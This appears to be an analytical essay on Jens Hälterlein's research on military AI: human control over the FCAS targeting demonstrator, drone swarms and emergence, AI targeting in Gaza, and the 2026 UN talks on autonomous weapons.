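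Koch places much of the responsibility in decisions made before an attack. When missiles skim the sea towards a frigate, its defences have to run fully automatically, because the crew sees the threat too late. But the commander chose to switch them on, and other people planned the mission and set the parameters. Koch compares working with AI to hunting with a dog. The hunter does not know exactly what is going on inside the dog, but training and experience have taught him how to use it.

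He describes the demonstrator as a way to find out what requirements such a system must meet and to show soldiers what AI can and cannot do. This somewhat weakens the criticism of the screenshot, because researchers build such prototypes to find flaws. In a 2021 white paper for the working group, Airbus engineers had applied the EU's 131-question checklist on trustworthy AI to possible uses in FCAS. They had themselves acknowledged the central problem, a trade-off between human intervention and operational efficiency.

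Some of Rieks's own examples support Hälterlein and Weber. He describes an operator who gets the blame for trusting the software if it was wrong and for ignoring it if it was right. He also mentions the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in 2002, which their anti-collision systems would have prevented if an air traffic controller under heavy pressure had not intervened. He says the lesson for aviation was to rely on the technology in case of doubt, which is hard to reconcile with a pilot who may always overrule the machine.

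### Impossible, or only costly?

The argument about speed shows that human control takes time. In the example above, an operator without software would need 33 minutes to examine all 100 vehicles. With it, she could check every flag in three or nine minutes, so she would still save time, but she would miss any targets the software did not flag. Even three minutes is far too long if a missile is on its way, though it may be quite acceptable if the target is a radar that has stood in the same field since morning.

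Hälterlein and Weber also call the threshold arbitrary, which is too strong. Suppose that destroying the wrong vehicle is k times as bad as letting a target go. Attacking is then the better choice only if the probability p that the vehicle is a target satisfies

p > k / (k + 1)

For k = 4 the limit is 80 per cent, so the vehicle at 83 per cent counts as a target and the one at 79 per cent does not. For k = 10 the limit is about 91 per cent, so neither does. Choosing k is a moral judgement, but a commander can make it openly and answer for it. This works only if about 83 of every 100 vehicles rated at 83 per cent really are targets, and Hälterlein is right to warn that such a number can be wrong too.

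They also claim that control would fail even without time pressure, because of opacity and automation bias. Opacity alone does not rule out control, as Koch's hunter shows. An operator needs to know how often the software is wrong and in what conditions, which is hard to establish in war because the enemy will try to deceive the software. Automation bias varies in strength, and control room staff in London rejected many of the facial recognition alerts despite it.

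The idea of the assemblage does not settle the question of human control either. Artillery crews in the First World War fired at coordinates from observers they might never have met. If control requires a person who decides independently of equipment and colleagues, armies lost it long before AI. If a whole arrangement of people and machines can have control, some designs will have more of it than others. On this evidence, meaningful human control makes an army less effective, perhaps too much so in fast, crowded situations if the army wants to win. Hälterlein and Weber do not show that such control is impossible everywhere.

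Hälterlein partly concedes this in his chapter for Bächle and Bareis. He writes that individual responsibility may be possible, "if at all", in manageable and unambiguous combat situations, but asks what use the software would be there. One possible use is searching a large, empty area for a few hidden vehicles, which is simple but very tedious.

### The soldier as a responsible subject

The chapter, "Governing Autonomies", repeats much of the analysis of the demonstrator but in terms of governmentality, which Hälterlein had earlier applied to consumers. Hälterlein mainly criticizes Koch's concept of "accountable responsibility", which requires a system's design to guarantee that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible. In Koch's view, AI supports this by relieving people of routine work. Hälterlein objects that the concept reverses the criticism of autonomous weapons, because more automation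 now counts as more human control.

Koch wants to produce this responsible person in two ways. The first is to extend *Innere Führung* to AI, with the demonstrator as a training device. *Innere Führung* has been the German army's leadership philosophy since the 1950s, and it requires soldiers to follow their conscience and the democratic constitution as well as their orders. The second is an interface that encourages the operator to reflect before she acts. Hälterlein regards both as neoliberal because they shape a person's character and surroundings and then leave the responsibility with her. She is in much the same position as the shopper with the plastic bag, though her choice has far worse consequences.

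"Neoliberal" is a doubtful word for this, however. *Innere Führung* was a response to the Nazi past, and the Nuremberg trials had already established that soldiers answer for their own crimes even under orders. Making soldiers responsible is much older than the kind of government Hälterlein describes. He objects that it is unfair to hold somebody responsible for a decision she has neither the time nor the knowledge to judge, and this objection is stronger without the label. His evidence also comes from the working group's website, which, as he notes, does not necessarily represent all its members. He has no evidence from soldiers who used the demonstrator.

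He ends by asking whether *Innere Führung* should lead soldiers to refuse such decisions altogether and engineers to refuse to develop military technology. He doubts that refusal would stop these weapons worldwide. Expert talks at the United Nations had failed to produce a binding agreement, so he warns against settling for voluntary commitments and ethical design. He calls for explicit prohibitions and legal control.

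### FCAS after the fighter

In June 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to scrap the joint fighter at the centre of the 100-billion-euro project, Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault had quarrelled over control and specifications, and the two countries wanted different aircraft. Ethics had little to do with the decision. Airbus has since proposed a mostly German consortium, while the German government has considered joining the British, Japanese and Italian programme, according to *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS. The choice was still open in mid-November, Linnemann (2026) wrote in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*.

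The combat cloud may continue, possibly under the old name. Since the decision support was to be part of it, the problems that Hälterlein and Weber describe could remain even without the fighter. Rieks's main safeguard, a pilot in the cockpit who makes the final decision, is less certain to remain. He relied on it partly because electronic warfare can cut the data link to a drone. Merz has openly questioned whether Germany still needs a new fighter with a pilot on board.

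## Drone swarms, public writing and current position, 2024 to 2026

Hälterlein's *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (2025), an article in the European Journal of International Security, deals with how armed forces came to want drone swarms and how they hope to control them. The operator in the FCAS demonstrator had only two labelled vehicles on her screen. If she commanded several hundred drones that coordinate among themselves, she could not follow each one. She would need to know what the whole group might do, and understanding a single recommendation would no longer help her much.

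He works from public documents, most of them about the US military: doctrine and strategy papers, reports by think tanks and military research institutes, manufacturers' statements, defence news and articles by roboticists. At least eleven states had announced swarm programmes by 2021, so he treats the American case as an example of a wider trend. He uses "swarm" only for machines that organise themselves, which excludes a hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots and light-show drones that follow preprogrammed paths.

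### From ant colonies to weapons

Biopolitics is Foucault's word for power that manages the life of a population, for example through public health, whereas earlier rulers mainly made laws and threatened punishment. A state that governs in the name of life can also wage war in the name of life, and it then has to separate the lives it protects from those it may destroy. Foucault was thinking of human populations, but Hälterlein calls his version "more-than-human" because it also includes animals and machines.

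Emergence means that a group behaves in a way that none of its members planned and that is hard to work out by looking at each member alone. Ants looking for food leave a trail of scent. Those that happen to take a short route get back sooner, so its scent builds up faster and attracts more ants, until most of the colony uses it even though no ant has compared the routes.

From the early 1980s, complexity scientists described ant colonies, financial markets and whole societies alike as systems of many parts that exchange information and adapt to one another. Military thinkers took up the idea in the 1990s. Hälterlein gives particular weight to a 2000 study for the RAND Corporation, in which John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt drew on bees, wolf packs and the history of war. They wanted small, dispersed units to attack a target from all sides, scatter, and regroup for the next attack.

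Arquilla and Ronfeldt had soldiers in mind. Meanwhile, roboticists were turning the behaviour of insects into algorithms, and armed forces began to combine these with Arquilla and Ronfeldt's ideas. In 2016 the Pentagon tested 103 small Perdix drones, which it described as sharing "a distributed brain". A few appeared to crash, but the Pentagon said the group could rearrange itself to cover the gaps. In Hälterlein's view, this changes the place of life in war, because liberal states had fought to protect life and their engineers now also model weapons on living things.

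### The price of adaptability

The central claim is that the benefits of emergence can't be separated from its risks. The interactions that let a swarm close a gap can also lead it to do something its commander never intended, at worst killing civilians or friendly troops, because a small local change may have a very large effect on the whole swarm. According to Hälterlein, unintended behaviour can start with the rules by which the drones respond to each other, an intervention by the operator, or surroundings that the designers did not foresee. Even in a simulation, the same scenario can end quite differently if the swarm starts from a slightly different state.

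This challenges the usual defence of autonomous weapons. Many governments, including the US government, rely on a human "on the loop", who sets the mission and can abort it but does not make each tactical decision. Some supporters think it is enough for a person to define the permitted types of target in advance. Hälterlein replies that neither arrangement removes the risk, because a swarm does more than carry out a fixed plan and nobody knows all the ways it might behave. Even enthusiasts such as Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought somebody had to keep "topsight", an overview of the whole battle.

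The argument is sound about interactions but weaker about life. Hälterlein writes that a robotic swarm inherits the risks of the natural swarm it imitates, but the danger seems to come from many parts reacting to each other, whatever inspired the design. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs that were not modelled on any natural swarm reacted to one another and helped drive American share prices down within minutes. Biopolitics does explain rather well why military planners found the idea of robotic swarms attractive.

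A swarm can also produce a reliable result when the details of its behaviour are unpredictable, as the ants show. Some limits that hold for each member also hold for the group. If no single drone can fire outside a marked area, the swarm cannot either, however strangely it behaves inside that area.

Other limits depend on the combined effect of the drones. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Suppose ten drones each find a target in the same street, and each strike would be acceptable on its own. Together, the ten strikes may bring down the buildings and block the residents' way out. A rule inside each drone does not prevent this unless the drones also track what the others are doing. Hälterlein's worry is most convincing in cases like this.

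### Steering at the "edge of chaos"

Since commanders cannot direct every machine in a swarm, the armed forces plan to steer the group as a whole within set limits. Their model is "mission command", in which a superior states the aim and leaves the execution to subordinates. In OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, small infantry units were to use up to 250 robots in a city. The commander would choose tactics from a playbook, and the swarm would send back information about what it was doing. The engineers call this "teaming" because the commander and the swarm inform and influence each other.

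In complexity science, the "edge of chaos" is the state in which a system has enough order to hold together and enough freedom to adapt. Hälterlein quotes Major John Schmitt, who led the revision of the US Marine Corps's command doctrine in the 1990s and wanted to keep an organisation "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'". A commander who interferes too much destroys the swarm's adaptability or provokes the behaviour she was trying to prevent. If she interferes too little, the swarm may fail in its mission or work against it. Hälterlein had found the same fear of governing too much and too little in the German AI strategy. He considers it typical of liberal government, which tries to use processes that run by themselves without suppressing them.

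Schmitt was talking about organisations made up of people, though. Roboticists now use similar language, which shows a shared way of thinking but is poor evidence of how an officer with 250 robots would behave, since she might order them to stay in one street.

Hälterlein concludes that the law should deal with the joint agency of people and machines, which he and Weber call the human-machine assemblage in their article. Under international humanitarian law, lawyers look for a human who decides, while the debate about autonomous weapons is about whether the human or the machine is in control. He thinks both approaches miss the hybrid control that is developing between humans and machines, and that the dangers multiply if lawyers look at only one side. He expressly denies that dealing with joint agency means giving up legal limits or accepting that swarms may or may not comply with the law.

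He does not say what such a law would contain, which is a serious gap. If responsibility belongs to an assemblage, a commander has an easy excuse. Existing law may also deal with swarms better than he suggests. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already prohibits attacks by means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If Hälterlein is right about emergence, that ban would cover many of the swarms he describes, and lawyers could apply it without first deciding who or what the agent is. New rules on joint agency would matter more for swarms that are predictable enough to be lawful but still make mistakes.

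### Promises and reported use

Much of the evidence for these swarms comes from people selling them or seeking money to build them. Hälterlein himself writes that "we should not take military and developer claims at face value". The claims are good evidence of what armies hope for, which is how he uses them, but they cannot show that a swarm in combat would be as adaptive as developers promise or as unpredictable as he fears. A 2020 policy report he cites described the technology as "rather brittle".

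His examples from actual wars are modest. In May 2021 the Israeli army used a swarm made by Elbit against Hamas to search for targets and pass on information. The German company Helsing says that its HX-2 attack drones "can assemble into swarms" and can find and engage a target after losing their data link. The second ability does not require a swarm. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, distinguishes such "last mile targeting" from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement and from the control of swarms. Helsing's advertising tends to blur this distinction.

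In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from a local company, Swarmer, more than a hundred times, usually with about three drones that together determined when to strike. That arguably meets Hälterlein's definition, although an officer can still monitor three drones.

Reports from 2026 describe extensive automation in war, but not the kind his article discusses. According to *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026) in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, uncrewed and increasingly automated systems had become central to the war in Ukraine. The German anti-militarist group IMI, citing the news site tagesschau.de, reported that the United States and Israel had used AI on a large scale to find targets in Iran. Using Palantir's Maven Smart System, they reportedly selected and attacked between several hundred and about 1,000 targets within 24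 hours early in the war. Software that speeds up target selection is therefore a more pressing problem, at least for now, than a swarm of hundreds of drones getting out of control. Hälterlein has also written about such software, for a different audience.

### What he tells the public

Paderborn University lists several of Hälterlein's pieces for general and political readers. The online magazine Telepolis published "AI in War: When Algorithms Decide over Life and Death" in 2024. In 2025, IMI's magazine Ausdruck published "AI out of Control", and the journal Marxistische Blätter published two articles in one issue, an overview of the hopes and risks of AI in warfare and a piece on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control. The title of his 2025 piece for netzpolitik.org, a news site on digital rights, includes the words "We need more critical debates and civil society engagement". Most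 of these outlets are on the left or close to civil-rights campaigns, so he was probably writing for people who already had doubts about military AI.

Hälterlein sets out his demands on governments in *Algorithmic Dehumanization*, an essay on the war in Gaza for the online magazine Berliner Gazette. The essay, which cites figures from May 2025, argues that AI made the killing faster but not more precise. An Israeli intelligence unit had developed three programs that marked people and buildings as targets and helped time the strikes. One of them, The Gospel, allowed the army to produce 100 targets in a day, when it had previously needed a year to produce 50.

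People still had to approve the targets, but Hälterlein writes that the army dropped the rule that two people check each one, and that a reviewer had about 20 seconds. The program Lavender, which marked individuals, was wrong in roughly one case in ten, and reviewers mostly checked only whether the person was male, which could not reveal that a man had been marked by mistake. The army also accepted in advance 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking Hamas fighter and more than 100 for a senior one. Many of these details come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine in 2024. The army replied that Lavender was only a database and that analysts examined every target independently.

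Hälterlein wrongly attributes to the Israeli army the estimate that about 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. Journalists calculated it by comparing the fighters named in an Israeli military database with the total death toll from Gaza's health ministry, so the 83 per cent may include fighters whom the army had not identified.

The figure is also weak evidence about precision. Hälterlein says that the deaths did not result from faulty data or technical errors, and that the army put destruction before careful selection. Under those rules, strikes based on an accurate program would also have killed many civilians. He also claims that the campaign would have been impossible without AI, but he does not show this, and air forces destroyed whole cities long before they had computers. His argument about speed is better. If an army is willing to accept so many civilian deaths, a quick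 supply of targets removes one of the few things that still slow it down.

The essay is also relevant to his dispute with the supporters of FCAS. He and Weber had written that real human control does not seem feasible. In the essay, he says that thorough checks would have been possible before 7 October 2023, but that the pace afterwards made them impractical. By his own account, then, people could have controlled these systems considerably better than they did, but the army chose to prioritise speed.

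He calls for international pressure, the prosecution of everyone responsible, and binding international rules on military AI. He does not think better accuracy and promises of responsible use are enough. He admits this may sound utopian, but points out that states have managed to regulate other weapons of mass destruction. The comparison is a little too hopeful. Inspectors can look for nerve gas in a factory, but a program that ranks targets may look much like any other database software, and an army can change it overnight.

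### The decision in Geneva

Governments have since moved slightly toward his position. On 17 November 2026, the legal scholar Marxsen (2026) wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that states had failed to ban fully autonomous weapons or to agree on a convention about AI in weapons. He urged Germany to press for international rules because its armed forces intend to use weapons with autonomous capabilities. Four days later, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text.

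The governments left open whether the rules will be binding, which is the point Hälterlein cares about most. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks also cover less than he demands. In Gaza a person approved each target, at least formally, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave programs like Lavender untouched. It would probably apply to a self-organising swarm, and the drafters will then have to decide how much unpredictability to allow.

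### His current position

Hälterlein was still at Paderborn in late 2025. His October 2025 article on swarming gives his affiliation as the Department of Media Studies, and the department's staff directory listed him as a research associate in November 2025.

There is little evidence of Hälterlein's position in 2026. The first phase of MeHuCo ended in March, and Paderborn University advertised a post in Weber's group, within the network, starting on 1 April. The notice does not mention a predecessor. In October 2026 the media sociology group's web page listed two research associates and a student assistant but not Hälterlein. He may have left when the first phase ended, or the page may be incomplete, since it did not list Weber either, although the group is hers.

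In April 2026, Jens Hälterlein's author page at the Berliner Gazette listed drone swarms and the ethical regulation of military AI as his current research topics, but did not list an employer. Eight weeks into 2026, Paderborn's publication list contained nothing from that year. The directory entry of November 2025 remains the latest firm evidence of his post.
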